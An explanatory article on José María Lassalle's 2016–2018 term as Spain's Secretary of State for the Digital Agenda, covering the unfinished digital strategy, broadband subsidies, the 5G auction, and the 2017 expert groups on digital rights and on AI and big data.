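# José María Lassalle as Spain's Secretary of State for the Digital Agenda, 2016–2018

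## What was Lassalle's post, and what plan did he draw up?

José María Lassalle Ruiz, a Spanish legal scholar, essayist and former politician, ran digital policy in Mariano Rajoy's government as Secretary of State for the Digital Agenda from November 2016 to June 2018. He drafted a national strategy and, in November 2017, presented a group of nine experts on artificial intelligence and big data. Born in Santander in 1966, he took a doctorate in law at the University of Cantabria in 1999 with a thesis on John Locke and the modern foundations of property, and later taught at several universities. From 2004 he represented Cantabria in the Congress of Deputies, the lower house of parliament, as a member of the conservative People's Party. In December 2011 he became Secretary of State for Culture, where he struggled to pass a law on arts patronage and to get through a dispute over VAT on culture.

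### The post and its limits

A Secretary of State in Spain ranks directly below a minister, runs a policy area and has no seat in the cabinet. Lassalle's area was "the Information Society and the Digital Agenda", and his department, the Secretariat of State of that name, went by the initials SESIAD. The minister above him was Álvaro Nadal, head of the new Ministry of Energy, Tourism and Digital Agenda (in Spanish, Ministerio de Energía, Turismo y Agenda Digital). Rajoy had created it that same month out of the old industry ministry, which lost industry and gained the digital agenda in its name, according to eSmartCity's *La agenda digital tendrá ministerio propio en el nuevo gobierno* (2016). The job itself was older than the ministry. Víctor Calvo-Sotelo had held it as Secretary of State "for Telecommunications and for the Information Society", the title in BOE's *Real Decreto 514/2016,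 de 18 de noviembre* (2016), the decree that removed him. (BOE is the Boletín Oficial del Estado, the official gazette.)

On 18 November 2016 the cabinet ended Lassalle's Culture appointment through BOE's *Real Decreto 505/2016, de 18 de noviembre* (2016) and gave him the digital post, on Nadal's proposal, through BOE's *Real Decreto 516/2016, de 18 de noviembre* (2016). He gave up his seat in Congress the following month.

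The exact date Lassalle left the post is unclear, because no decree ending his appointment has come to light. Congress passed a motion of no confidence on 1 June 2018, and BOE's *Real Decreto 352/2018, de 1 de junio* (2018) ended the terms of Rajoy's ministers, who stayed on as caretakers until the new government took office. That decree covers members of the government, and a Secretary of State is not one. La Moncloa's *Consejo de Ministros* (2018), the prime minister's office's record of the 15 June cabinet meeting, lists the appointment of his successor, Francisco Polo, so the handover took place in the first half of June. By then SESIAD had moved to the economy ministry, as eSmartCity's *Francisco Polo, nuevo secretario de Estado para la Sociedad de la Información* (2018) reported.

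Lassalle had substantial powers, most of them over telecommunications. The fullest description is in BOE's *Real Decreto 903/2017, de 13 de octubre* (2017), which the cabinet adopted eleven months into his tenure. SESIAD planned telecommunications policy and drafted the rules. It managed the radio spectrum and telephone numbering and issued the licences to use them. It also licensed national broadcasters, inspected and fined companies in all these sectors, settled disputes between operators and their customers, and exercised the ministry's powers over internet addresses ending in .es. It administered European regional development funds for digital projects in the 2014–2020 period. Two public bodies answered to the ministry through SESIAD: Red.es, a state-owned entity that carries out digital programmes, and INCIBE, the national cybersecurity institute.

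All of this came "under the superior direction" of the minister. The decree does not mention artificial intelligence among SESIAD's functions. The nearest item is that a sub-directorate was to promote research in "enabling" digital technologies.

Other ministries were responsible for much of what a digital strategy would need. Industry had moved to a separate Ministry of Economy, Industry and Competitiveness, whose structure is set out in BOE's *Real Decreto 531/2017, de 26 de mayo* (2017). SESIAD could only collaborate with that ministry on the prices and costs of electronic communications, and with other departments on copyright. The finance ministry handled tax, and the education ministry handled schools. Lassalle could include all these areas in a plan, but he could not order the other ministries to carry it out.

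The government also lacked a majority in Congress, where the People's Party held 137 of the 350 seats. An ordinary bill passes when the votes in favour outnumber the votes against, so Rajoy's ministers needed votes or abstentions from other parties for every law. An organic law, which the constitution requires for matters of fundamental rights, needs an absolute majority of 176, which meant at least 39 votes from other parties. Data protection is one of those matters, and SESIAD was counting on a new data protection act. The government could issue a decree-law with immediate effect, but Congress then had thirty days to ratify or reject it.

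The government had the same trouble with budgets. The 2017 budget act dates from 27 June 2017, almost halfway through the year it covered, and according to La Moncloa the state was still running on it when the cabinet met on 15 June 2018. The government could make appointments, organise departments, award grants within an existing budget and issue strategy papers without a vote in parliament. A minority government could therefore adopt a strategy easily, but it would need a parliamentary majority to turn the contents into law.

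### Why the 2013 agenda needed a successor

Spanish governments had been writing digital plans since 1999. When Lassalle took office, the plan in force was the Digital Agenda for Spain, which the cabinet had approved in February 2013 after a public consultation and a presentation in Congress. According to Digital AV Magazine's report on his appointment, *La agenda digital española será responsabilidad de José María Lassalle* (2016), Spain needed a new agenda to reach the European Union's digital targets for 2020.

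Eight months later the Ministerio de Energía, Turismo y Agenda Digital argued almost the reverse in its consultation paper, *Consulta pública sobre la Estrategia Digital para una España Inteligente*. It reported that Spain had comfortably met the old agenda's network targets for 2015 and could reach those for 2020. The measures under the 2013 plans were finished or under way, apart from a small share (9% in the first eight plans) that the government had cancelled as redundant or unnecessary. In the ministry's view, the old agenda had largely achieved its aims, but the issues had changed. The ministry pointed to the commercial use of data, the power of online platforms, automation and artificial intelligence, rules written for older businesses, the need for faster and safer networks, and the rights of citizens online. Germany, France and the United Kingdom had all published new digital strategies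 since 2015, and the European Commission had revised its own in May 2017.

The ministry's figures partly support this, though they also show where the 2013 agenda had fallen short. On the European Commission's Digital Economy and Society Index, which scores each member state from 0 to 100, Spain had been above the EU average since 2015 and was ahead of France and Italy. In 2017 it ranked sixth of 28 for digital public services but only sixteenth for human capital, which measures people's skills and use of the internet. Spain had good networks, but the OECD put the share of Spaniards without digital skills at 23%, against an average of 15% across its members.

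### The consultation and the five pillars

Lassalle announced the new plan, the Digital Strategy for a Smart Spain, in Santander in June 2017. The date comes from *Respuesta Consulta*, a reply by the industry association DigitalES to a parallel consultation on 5G mobile networks. SESIAD then invited anyone to comment on a draft structure from 28 July to 30 September, according to the Ministerio de Energía, Turismo y Agenda Digital's *Resultados preliminares de la consulta pública sobre la Estrategia Digital*. The form listed problems and remedies to tick, asked respondents to pick their top three or five, and included boxes for anything missing.

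The draft had five pillars:

1. Data economy. European law already covered personal data, but nobody had settled who owns other kinds of data or on what terms companies may trade them. The ministry wanted a working data market that small firms could enter.

2. Ecosystems 4.0, a label for businesses, start-ups and public services going digital. The main aim was to get small companies to digitise, with help tailored to their size and line of work. Spain had more than three million firms with fewer than ten workers, and these were the furthest behind.

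3. Smart regulation. Online platforms often competed with traditional companies under lighter rules and could avoid tax in the countries where their customers lived. The ministry proposed a tax reform to make digital businesses pay the correct amount in Spain.

4. Technological infrastructure. Every home, rural or urban, was to have access to a connection of at least 100 megabits per second by 2025, a goal that Spain shared with the rest of the EU.

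5. Citizenship and digital employment. Only 53% of people had basic digital skills in 2016, against 56% in the EU, and the ministry wanted to raise that share. The same pillar included a guarantee of privacy, security, equality and the protection of minors online, under the grand heading of "the Digital Constitution".

Artificial intelligence had a small place in the plan. It came last on a list of thirteen technologies that were candidates for public support, and the regulation pillar mentioned it as one of the things changing traditional industries. In the data pillar, the ministry wrote of a need to regulate the growing surrender of sovereignty to algorithms in decision-making, but it did not propose how to do so.

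That is fairly typical of the document. Outside the infrastructure pillar, the pillar descriptions contain hardly any deadlines or sums of money for new measures. The document outlined subjects and attached a questionnaire, which asked respondents what time horizon the strategy should have. The pillars also differed a good deal in what they required. SESIAD already had the powers and some of the funds for networks, but the tax reform needed the finance ministry and then a law, and the government was well short of a majority.

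### What respondents objected to

Some of the replies the ministry published concerned the plan's structure. Multinacionales por Marca España, an association of multinational companies, answered "no" when asked whether the five pillars were adequate, and wanted a sixth on "digital government". The draft treated online public services as one item under Ecosystems 4.0. The association considered that idea out of date and said administrations should reorganise themselves around digital tools, share information across departments and offer people services before they ask. It conceded that Spain ranked well internationally but argued that the gap with the rest of Europe was growing, because Spanish administrations made little use of automation and artificial intelligence. Its figures were mostly about what citizens expect from public services, so they support the case for better services but do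 not measure how far behind the administrations were.

The proposal was also awkward for SESIAD because a whole pillar on the inner workings of the state would have taken Lassalle's strategy further into other departments' areas of responsibility. The Ministry of Finance and Public Administrations was one of the two ministries that had written the 2013 agenda.

A second complaint concerned the infrastructure pillar, which covered little besides networks. Multinacionales por Marca España wanted it to include data centres, cloud platforms and submarine cables. DigitalES also wanted cloud services included, arguing that Spain's networks and geography could make the country a centre of cloud services for southern Europe and north Africa. DigitalES accepted the five pillars as suitable but asked for two more, on education and digital content. Its proposed content pillar combined a general case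 for Spanish-language production with the industry's commercial wishes, including faster blocking of pirated material and equal regulatory burdens for internet video services.

The Instituto de la Ingeniería de España raised a narrower objection in its completed copy of the consultation form, *Consulta pública sobre la Estrategia Digital para una España Inteligente*. It pointed out that the list of challenges on the ownership, value and ethics of data left out the shortage of people qualified to manage it, although the ministry had described that shortage in its introduction to the questions. The institute also answered that information on existing public programmes for companies was hard to find, which suggests that new programmes alone would not have been enough. It put artificial intelligence first among its five priority technologies.

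Whether any of this changed the plan is impossible to tell without a final text to compare.

### The interministerial group and the missing approval

The introduction to the consultation set no date for the finished strategy, and by the following winter it was still unfinished. On 16 February 2018 the cabinet agreed to set up an Interministerial Working Group for the Digital Transformation of the Economy, with Lassalle in the chair. The announcement, Ministry of Energy, Tourism and Digital Agenda's *Creation of the Interministerial Working Group for the Digital Transformation of the Economy* (2018), names nine member ministries:

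- Energy, Tourism and Digital Agenda
- Economy, Industry and Competitiveness
- Finance and Public Function
- Presidency and Territorial Administrations
- Employment and Social Security
- Education, Culture and Sport
- Agriculture, Fisheries, Food and Environment
- Health, Social Services and Equality
- Development

The prime minister's Economic Office was the tenth member. The multinationals' association had asked for the justice, interior, education and employment departments to take part in the strategy, but only education and employment were in the group.

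The group was to coordinate the digital projects that ministries were already running separately and to write a plan to promote the digital transformation of the economy. The plan was to set out what each department would do, with what instruments and by when, details that the 2017 draft had mostly lacked. As chairman, Lassalle also gained a formal way to reach departments he did not control, but he still depended on their agreement because he ranked below the cabinet.

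But the group added a step to preparing the Digital Strategy for a Smart Spain, because the measures in its plan were to go into that strategy. The ministry said on 27 February 2018 that the strategy was still in preparation. It could not be completed until nine ministries had agreed on their parts of it, and the government fell fifteen weeks after the cabinet created the group.

There is no known record of the cabinet approving the strategy or of the group finishing a plan. The cabinet had about three months after the notice of 27 February in which it could have acted, so the lack of a record doesn't prove that it never did. On the available evidence, the strategy did not get beyond public consultation and drafting, and the 2013 agenda remained the last national digital plan that Rajoy's cabinet is known to have approved.

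## What did he do for connectivity and the digital economy?

While the strategy waited on nine ministries, SESIAD took measures of its own, most of which awarded grants or allocated radio frequencies.

### How far coverage grew, and who paid for it

The ministry measures broadband coverage on 30 June each year. In 2017, networks of at least 100 megabits per second (Mbps) reached 76% of the population and networks of at least 30 Mbps reached 81%, according to the ministry's *El 76% de los españoles ya disponen de cobertura de Internet* (2018). Both figures were six points higher than in June 2016, five months before Lassalle's appointment. Over the same twelve months, fibre coverage grew by more than eight points and rural coverage at 100 Mbps by eleven.

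Lassalle can take little credit for that rise. His first call for subsidy bids closed on 15 June 2017, two weeks before the count, so none of the new networks came from it. The ministry attributed the fibre roll-out mainly to private operators building their own networks. Public money had also helped since 2013 through a scheme he inherited, the Programme for the Extension of New-Generation Broadband. The ministry's *El Gobierno presenta el Plan 300x100 para llevar fibra a 300 Mbit/s* (2018) reports that Spain had 1.9 million fibre accesses in 2012 and 33.6 million by March 2018. Between 2013 and 2017, it adds, the scheme granted €216 million for networks to reach about 3.6 million homes and businesses. That is roughly one home or business for every nine accesses in 2018, though the two counts may not use the same unit.

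The figure of 3.6 million premises also seems to exceed what operators had built. The ministry wrote in May 2018 that the scheme had already taken fibre to all of them, but nearly half of the €216 million appears to come from the 2017 call, whose winners had until the end of 2019 to finish.

Fewer figures are available for the end of the term. The next government was still quoting 76% in September 2018. The Spanish government's *Broadband coverage at 100Mbps reaches 88% of the population* (2021) puts rural coverage at 63% in June 2020 and reports a gain of 25 points since June 2018. The gain must be rural, because a national rise of that size would put national coverage in 2018 well below its 2017 level. This implies that rural coverage was about 38% in June 2018, the month Lassalle left.

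### The broadband subsidies

A broadband subsidy pays an operator to build where it would otherwise lose money. The ministry first identifies "white zones", places with no fast network and no operator planning one in the next three years. Most are rural. Operators then compete for grants to cover them.

Lassalle signed the 2017 grant call on 9 May, and BOE's *Extracto de la Resolución de la Secretaría de Estado* (2017) sets out its terms. The maximum grant ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the region, and scoring gave the most weight to low aid per user reached. Operators received the money in advance, against guarantees for half of it. They also had to offer wholesale access to the new network so that rival companies could sell services over it. Scoring by aid per user helps the budget reach more people, but it probably favours larger villages over scattered houses.

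The cabinet had authorised €100 million for that call in April (eSmartCity, 2017), and Lassalle added €5 million in a BOE notice (2017) that October. The only account of the awards found so far is an undated notice from a tourism association, Clúster Turismo de Galicia's *Aids from the Ministry of Energy, Tourism and Digital Agenda for broadband*. It reports 138 projects and more than 1.15 million homes and business premises.

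A smaller scheme paid users instead of operators. On 6 October 2017 the cabinet approved grants of up to €400 towards the equipment and installation for a 30 Mbps connection, by cable, radio or satellite, in places where coverage was below 10 Mbps. Residents, small firms, non-profit bodies and councils serving up to 5,000 inhabitants could apply. The ministry's *El Gobierno aprueba ayudas para extender la banda ancha* (2017) estimated that 1.85 million households, a tenth of the population, lacked 10 Mbps coverage. Red.es was to run the scheme until the end of 2020. No figures on take-up have been found.

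On 21 March 2018 Rajoy himself presented the biggest promise of Lassalle's term, the "300x100" plan, which was to bring fibre at 300 Mbps to 100% of Spain's population centres by 2021. It had a budget of €525 million, of which €395 million was to come from European regional funds. The ministry expected the plan to reach 95% of the population of each province. According to eSmartCity (2018), Rajoy acknowledged the gap and announced a further €45 million for people living outside the centres.

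SESIAD opened only the first call. The ministry published it on 17 April, with a ceiling of €150 million, and accepted applications until 16 May, according to its announcement (2018). The government fell two weeks after the deadline, and the next government chose the winners.

| Call | Funds available | Aid awarded | Projects | Total investment, with operators' share | Government that made the awards |
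|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | €105m | almost €105m | 138 | €169.5m | Rajoy's |
| 2018 | up to €150m | €130m | 203 | €202m | its successor |
| 2019 | about €150m | €140m | 125 | €200m | its successor |

eSmartCity (2018) reported that the 2018 awards were to cover 1.25 million homes and businesses, and the trade site Casadomo (2019) gave the results of the following year's call. The successors therefore kept the scheme going at roughly the scale Rajoy had announced, and Casadomo (2021) reported another €36.8 million in awards in 2021. But in June 2020, a year and a half before the target's deadline, 12% of the population still lacked a connection of even 100 Mbps, a third of the promised speed.

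### The 5G plan and the spectrum auction

The ministry published its National 5G Plan on 1 December 2017, after a July consultation that drew 51 responses, according to the Spanish text, *Plan Nacional 5G 2018-2020*. It expected the mass market for fifth-generation mobile networks to arrive around 2020 and wanted operators and industry to have tested the technology by then. The English version, *Spain's 5G National Plan 2018-20*, lists four commitments that are easy to check:

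- an immediate tender of the 3.6–3.8 GHz band, part of the main range for early 5G in Europe
- a tender of the 1452–1492 MHz band, which can add download capacity
- a timetable, by 30 June 2018, for clearing television from the 700 MHz band, which respondents wanted for rural areas and indoor coverage
- a first call for pilot projects in the first quarter of 2018

Work on the 5G pilots began first. On 23 February 2018 the cabinet authorised Red.es to grant €20 million for two of them, and Lassalle issued a resolution opening frequencies for the tests, according to the ministry's *El Gobierno aprueba la convocatoria de dos proyectos piloto de tecnología 5G* (2018). There is no sign that Red.es awarded the money before he left office.

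The tenders ran late. In December, eSmartCity (2017) had reported that both would come at the start of 2018. The ministry called the 3.6–3.8 GHz auction on 25 May, a week before Congress voted Rajoy out, through BOE's *Orden ETU/531/2018* (2018). The 1452–1492 MHz tender seems not to have happened in these years. The Spanish government (2021) counted the July 2021 auction of the 700 MHz band as the country's third 5G auction, and the first two were both for 3.6–3.8 GHz. Some respondents to the consultation had opposed a tender limited to 1452–1492 MHz and wanted the state to free a wider stretch around it first. Under the plan, the tender stayed narrow and work on the wider band would come later. It is unknown whether the objection delayed the tender.

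Respondents also questioned whether Spanish law made it easy enough to install the many new antennas that 5G would need. The ministry answered that a 2014 telecommunications act had already removed most licensing requirements for masts on private land and allowed operators to share equipment, so it saw no need for special changes.

A spectrum auction sells the exclusive right to transmit on a set of frequencies for a fixed period. In this auction, the state offered 200 MHz in 40 national blocks, each with a reserve price of €2.5 million and a term of 20 years. The ministry's *Agenda Digital convoca la subasta de la banda de frecuencias* (2018) describes a procedure in which companies bid on all the blocks at once, in rounds, until a round brought no new bids. No operator could hold more than 120 MHz across the wider 3.4–3.8 GHz range, including what it already owned. Winners paid a twentieth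 of the price at the start and the rest in yearly instalments.

Bidding began on 18 July 2018, under the new government, and took 34 rounds. Bidders could not simply hold back until others had bid, because the rules required a rising level of activity: 60% in the first four rounds, 80% in the next nineteen and 100% in the last eleven. Each block sold for between €9.6 million and €12.7 million. Vodafone bought 90 MHz for €198 million, Orange 60 MHz for €132 million and Telefónica 50 MHz for €107 million. MásMóvil, the fourth bidder, won no blocks but already held 80 MHz, according to the 5G Observatory's *3.6-3.8 GHz Spanish 5G spectrum auction raised 438 million EUR*.

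The auction raised €437.6 million, more than four times the reserve price. The Ministerio de Economía y Empresa's *Nota informativa sobre la subasta de espectro banda 3600-3800 MHz* puts the Treasury's total revenue over 20 years at €1.41 billion. Most of that, €869 million, is the fee operators pay for reserving spectrum, and the rest is the auction price with interest. The new government formally closed the auction on 29 October through BOE's *Orden ECE/1161/2018* (2018).

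Lassalle's department planned the auction and the ministry wrote the rules. The next government ran the auction under those rules without calling a new one. It also issued the 700 MHz timetable, which set June 2020 as the date for clearing the band (eSmartCity, 5 July 2018).

### Smart territories and the Red.es calls

Lassalle announced a plan for "smart territories" in Málaga on 7 June 2017, according to the ministry's *Agenda Digital anuncia la Estrategia de Territorios Inteligentes* (2017). It continued a smart cities plan that the previous government had launched in March 2015 with €153 million (eSmartCity, 2015). Lassalle's version had €170 million and covered rural areas and tourism as well as cities. The plan was to use sensors, data and shared technical standards to run local services.

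Nadal and Lassalle presented the plan to business associations in December. eSmartCity (2017) reported that AMETIC, which represents Spain's technology industry, welcomed it and that AMETIC's president singled out the "virtual interoperability laboratories", where public bodies and companies could test whether their systems worked together. The ministry published the plan on 29 December, according to eSmartCity (2018). The plan listed 5G pilots among its priorities. The cabinet later described the €20 million for pilots as serving both plans, so adding the two budgets together could count that money twice.

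By then Lassalle had signed a framework agreement with the federation of Spanish municipalities (BOE, 2018), and Red.es had started inviting applications. One call offered budgets of up to €6 million each for smart tourism projects (BOE, 2017). Another set aside €30 million for pilots in what the plan called the cities' "internal objects", such as stations, ports, markets and museums (BOE, 2017). Seventeen large cities could compete for six pilots, with a deadline of 29 June 2018 (eSmartCity, 2018). Lassalle had left office by that date, so choosing the pilots was left to others.

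### The experts on digital rights

SESIAD began working on citizens' rights before the AI group existed. On 28 March 2017 Nadal chaired the first meeting of a Working Group on Citizens' Digital Rights, with Lassalle present. According to the ministry's *Constituido el Grupo de Trabajo sobre Derechos Digitales de los Ciudadanos* (2017), the group was to spend the year assessing how well the law protected people online, promoting a neutral public debate and contributing to European policy. Its conclusions were to be a basis for future legislation.

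The group had seven members:

- José Luis Piñar, a law professor and former head of the Spanish data protection agency
- Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo, a law professor and former justice minister
- Ricard Martínez, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Valencia
- Diego Naranjo, of the campaign network European Digital Rights
- Miguel Pérez Subías, president of an association of internet users
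- Christoph Steck, director of public policy at Telefónica
- Ofelia Tejerina, a lawyer and secretary general of another users' association

Campaigners and users had three seats. Industry's presence went beyond Steck. Piñar directed a university chair on privacy named after Google, and Martínez directed one named after Microsoft, according to the ministry's *Integrantes del Grupo de Trabajo sobre Derechos Digitales de los Ciudadanos*.

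The group's first public output was a conference at the Reina Sofía museum in Madrid on 30 May 2017. Lassalle opened it by arguing that society had a duty to consider how technology was changing privacy, dignity and security, eSmartCity (2017) reported. The opening session was about whether digital life creates new rights or only extends existing ones online, according to the programme, EDRi's *Digital Rights of Citizens* (2017). The group was due to keep meeting through 2017, but no final report has been found.

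Title X of Spain's data protection law of 5 December 2018 lists digital rights, including internet neutrality, the right to be forgotten in search results and the right to disconnect from work. The government's bill did not include this title. Rallo Lombarte (2020), in *Una nueva generación de derechos digitales*, traces it to an amendment from the Socialist group, then in opposition, which the parliamentary gazette published in April 2018.

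One document, a chapter in López Calvo's collection *La adaptación al nuevo marco de protección de datos tras el RGPD* (2019), connects the group with the law. It states that the amendments were meant to regulate some of the questions raised in the group's work. This shows that the two shared some subjects, but not that the group influenced the amendments. The same chapter dates a Socialist motion on digital rights to 27 March 2017, the day before the group first met, so the party's interest in the subject did not come from SESIAD. Piñar himself was involved with the government's bill. At a Congreso de los Diputados hearing in February 2018, a speaker expected him to explain how a panel appointed by the minister had worked on it.

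Newsbook (2018) reported that AMETIC and Adigital, the digital economy association, objected to adding the rights to a data protection bill and asked for a slower process involving civil society, academics and the affected industries. Their complaint was about the amendments, not SESIAD, and if anything it supported the kind of debate the 2017 group was meant to lead. Five of the group's seven members later took part in such a process, as advisers on the Digital Rights Charter that the Spanish government (2021) published under a different prime minister.

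## What was the 2017 expert group on AI asked to do?

On 14 November 2017, six weeks after the consultation on the strategy closed, Lassalle presented nine specialists who were to study artificial intelligence and big data (the analysis of very large data sets). The ministry called them the "Grupo de Sabios" (group of wise people). They were its second panel of outside experts that year, after the one on digital rights.

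### A white paper, then two codes

The only known statement of the group's mandate is the ministry's short press release, *Constituido el Grupo de Sabios sobre Inteligencia Artificial y Big Data* (2017). The experts were to address the social, legal and ethical implications of using AI and big data in the private sector, public administration and society in general. They had six months to present their conclusions in a white paper (a report that sets out a problem and recommends policy). The paper was to include an assessment of the growing use of data by public administrations and companies.

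The government would then use the experts' recommendations to promote two more documents, an ethical code on the use of data in public administration and a code of good practice for companies that use AI and data. The release does not assign the writing of either code to the experts. The ministry did not say who would write them, by when, or what would happen to a company that ignored its code.

The wording is also inconsistent about AI. The diagnosis and the code for public bodies were both to cover the use of data, while only the description of the companies' code mentions AI by name. The ministry may just have been using the terms loosely, since the remit does include AI in public administration. But the difference could have mattered in practice, because a code on data use can specify which records an agency may combine and still leave open whether a program should decide who gets a benefit.

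Both codes would have had to comply with binding law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applied from 25 May 2018, eleven days after the experts' six months ended, and it covers companies and public bodies when they handle personal data. The codes would probably have been most useful on questions the regulation left open, such as how to share industrial data that does not identify anyone.

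### A part of the digital strategy

The ministry placed the group, the white paper and both codes in the first pillar of the Digital Strategy for a Smart Spain, which covered data. It did not present the group as the start of a Spanish national AI strategy, though in hindsight it looks like that. By November the ministry was calling the pillar "data economy and society" instead of "data economy", a small sign that the draft had changed since July.

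The group's remit does not mention research funding, the training of specialists or support for industry, which a national AI strategy would normally cover. No statement has been found from Lassalle's term in which he or any of the nine experts called the white paper a step towards such a strategy.

The closest evidence of the group's task is a later remark by one of its members, Nuria Oliver, in the elDiario.es interview *Nuria Oliver desea contribuir a una Academia que inspire a futuras ingenieras* (2018). Asked in December 2018 whether the white paper would ever come out, she said that most neighbouring countries had published AI strategies or were doing so, and that Spain should not wait too long. She seems to have seen the paper as Spain's counterpart to those strategies. But Rajoy's government had left office six months earlier, so her remark is weak evidence of what Lassalle intended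 in 2017.

Spain made one international commitment on AI in 2018. It signed a declaration of cooperation on AI with every other EU member state and Norway, in connection with that year's Digital Day, an EU event on digital policy (European Commission, 2018). The signatories promised to work together more closely, but the declaration was not a plan for Spain.

In France, Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave a similar task to Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, whose mission ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. The resulting report, AI for Humanity's *For a Meaningful AI*, covers economic policy and the training of AI specialists, and credits ten assistants. President Emmanuel Macron then adopted a national AI strategy, which Suárez (2018) described as the state using its budget, its schools and a declaration of intent to lay claim to the future. Lassalle's experts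 also had six months, but their mandate came from an official below cabinet rank, and the ministry announced no staff or budget for them.

In September 2017 José Manuel Leceta, the head of Red.es, stood in for Lassalle at an industry conference and said the digital strategy would come out in early 2018 (Newsbook, 2017). The experts' white paper was not due until the middle of May, so on that schedule the ministry would have published the strategy months before it had their recommendations. Perhaps the ministry saw the white paper as a measure for carrying out the strategy, or already expected the strategy to run late, as it did.

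### The nine members

The ministry published profiles of the members in *Integrantes del Grupo de Sabios sobre Inteligencia Artificial y Big Data*. Five of the nine were women.

| Member | Main posts in November 2017 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Elena Alfaro | Global head of data and open innovation at the bank BBVA | Machine learning for banking products |
| Elena Gil | Global director of big data for business customers at Telefónica; head of its data unit, LUCA | Data services for companies and public administrations |
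| Nuria Oliver | Director of data science research at Vodafone; chief data scientist at Data-Pop Alliance | AI research |
| Asunción Gómez | Vice-rector for research at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid | AI research, especially ways of structuring knowledge for computers |
| Lorena Jaume-Palasí | Executive director of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that examines automated decisions | Philosophy of law and the ethics of automation |
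| Miguel Luengo-Oroz | Chief data scientist at UN Global Pulse, the United Nations' data initiative | Data and AI for development and humanitarian work |
| Andrés Pedreño | Professor of applied economics and former rector at the University of Alicante | Economics |
| Javier Plaza Penadés | Professor of civil law and vice-dean at the University of Valencia | Technology law and European private law |
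| Eduardo Vázquez de Castro | Senior lecturer in civil law at the University of Cantabria; vice-rector of the Menéndez Pelayo International University | Technology law and online dispute resolution |

The group was strong on the technology and on how large organisations used it. Alfaro, Gil and Oliver worked for large companies. Alfaro and Gil ran data operations, while Oliver was a scientist with more than twenty years in research. She and Gómez gave the group a solid grounding in AI, and Luengo-Oroz knew about non-commercial uses of data.

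BBVA, Telefónica and Vodafone had seats in the group and an interest in the code of good practice, which was meant for firms like them. Telefónica also had an interest in the other code, because Gil's unit sold big data services to public administrations. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that anyone would have argued for weak rules. The ministry needed people who knew how companies work, because a code that ignored this would probably have failed. Still, only Jaume-Palasí came from an organisation set up to scrutinise algorithms. Small firms had no seat, although the strategy's main aim for business was to help them digitise.

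The group's legal expertise was narrow. Two of its nine members, Plaza and Vázquez, were lawyers, but both specialised in civil law and they edited the same journal on law and new technologies. Civil law governs relations between private parties, including contracts, property and compensation for harm, so it fits the questions of who owns data and who pays when an automated system causes damage. One of the two codes, however, was for public bodies, which answer mainly to administrative and constitutional law, and none of the nine profiles shows a specialism in either. The group also had no serving official from a ministry, regional government or town council, though Pedreño had sat on an advisory council on electronic administration.

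The digital rights group did have that expertise. Its members included Martínez and Piñar, and Piñar held a chair in administrative law, according to the biographical note in Piñar Mañas (2018). The ministry may have thought that this earlier group was enough to cover public law, but there is no record of the two groups working together. Newsbook reported that Leceta had said in September that the rights group's results would appear within days, but they have not been found.

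"Society in general" was the hardest part of the remit to staff. Pedreño could cover the economic effects and Jaume-Palasí the ethics, but the group had no trade unionist and nobody from a consumer association or the data protection agency. The experts could have filled some of these gaps by taking outside evidence, but it is not known whether they did.

No criticism of the group's membership from the time has been found, but this is weak evidence that people approved of it, because little independent coverage has been found. The trade site eSmartCity, for example, reproduced most of the ministry's release without comment.

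### Lassalle on data, ethics and AI

No direct quotation from Lassalle about AI during his time in office has been found. The release on the expert group does not quote him, and the reported part of his May 2017 speech at the Reina Sofía museum was about technology in general. The best evidence is therefore his department's consultation paper, which gives SESIAD's position and may not be in his words.

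SESIAD was enthusiastic about the economic value of data, which it called the raw material of the twenty-first century. The ministry said the data economy was already worth almost €42 billion in Spain, or 1.7% of GDP, and employed 356,000 people. But companies could now predict how individual consumers would behave, and SESIAD also asked how citizens could be sure that others were making good use of the data they generated.

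The questionnaire did much less with these concerns. One heading promised "ownership, value and ethics of data", and respondents could choose from five challenges under it:

- users' privacy
- ownership of data
- putting a value on data
- managing that value
- rules on the flow, storage, transmission and protection of data

The list includes privacy, which is an ethical matter, but it has no item on biased algorithms, on explaining an automated decision or on who is responsible for a wrong one. The suggested remedies included "basic principles" but not an ethical code. They also included having public administrations use big data to evaluate their own policies. SESIAD was thus considering more use of these tools in government before it had a code for them, which gives the public-sector code of November a clear purpose. Lassalle appears to have given the expert group the questions that his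 department had raised in July and not answered.

### What the group had done by May 2018

There are no known minutes, interim reports or drafts from the group's first six months. The ministry had not named a chair or published a meeting schedule. The main evidence of activity is a public debate on AI and society that the ministry and Red.es planned for 31 May 2018 in Alcalá de Henares, near Madrid.

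The notices for the debate show that the white paper was late. On 14 May, the day the six months ended, Universidad Miguel Hernández's *Artificial intelligence and society* (2018) still described the paper as forthcoming. On 25 May, eSmartCity (2018) reported that the experts were writing it and that ideas from the debate would be added to their conclusions. The original deadline passed before the government fell, so the change of government cannot explain that first delay.

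The delay was probably modest. Oliver told elDiario.es that the work had been well on track and that the plan was to publish on 31 July, eleven weeks after the six months ended. The two dates could be compatible if the six months covered only the writing, but eSmartCity reported that the writing was still under way in late May. Parc Científic de la Universitat de València's *Presentation of the ebook 'Big Data and Artificial Intelligence'* (2018), a notice for an event that December, mentions a draft. So a text seems to have existed by the end of the year, though how much of it the experts had written by May is unknown.

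Five of the nine were on the programme for the debate. Oliver was to open it with a talk on AI and citizenship. Jaume-Palasí would then discuss why AI deserved attention, alongside Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Ramón López de Mántaras, who directed the AI institute of Spain's national research council. Luengo-Oroz was to join a panel on how society should respond. Alfaro and Gil were to discuss companies' responsibilities with speakers from Banco Santander and Amazon, so everyone on that panel worked for a large company. Pedreño, Gómez and the two lawyers were not listed.

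The programme went further into ethics than the 2017 questionnaire. Krishna Gummadi, of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, was to speak on discrimination in algorithmic decisions, which was not among SESIAD's five challenges. If the experts used the debate as eSmartCity described, the white paper would probably have dealt with bias as well as privacy and ownership.

Lassalle was due to join an hour-long discussion on the role of states, with the head of Italy's digital agency and the coordinator of Mexico's digital strategy. According to Universidad Miguel Hernández, one of the questions was what strategies states should develop to get the most out of new technologies. There is no closer link between Lassalle and a public discussion of national AI strategy in the known record of his term. Both accounts of the event date from before it, and no report has been found that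 it took place or that he spoke. It was scheduled for the day before Congress voted Rajoy out of office.

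## What became of the expert group's work after June 2018?

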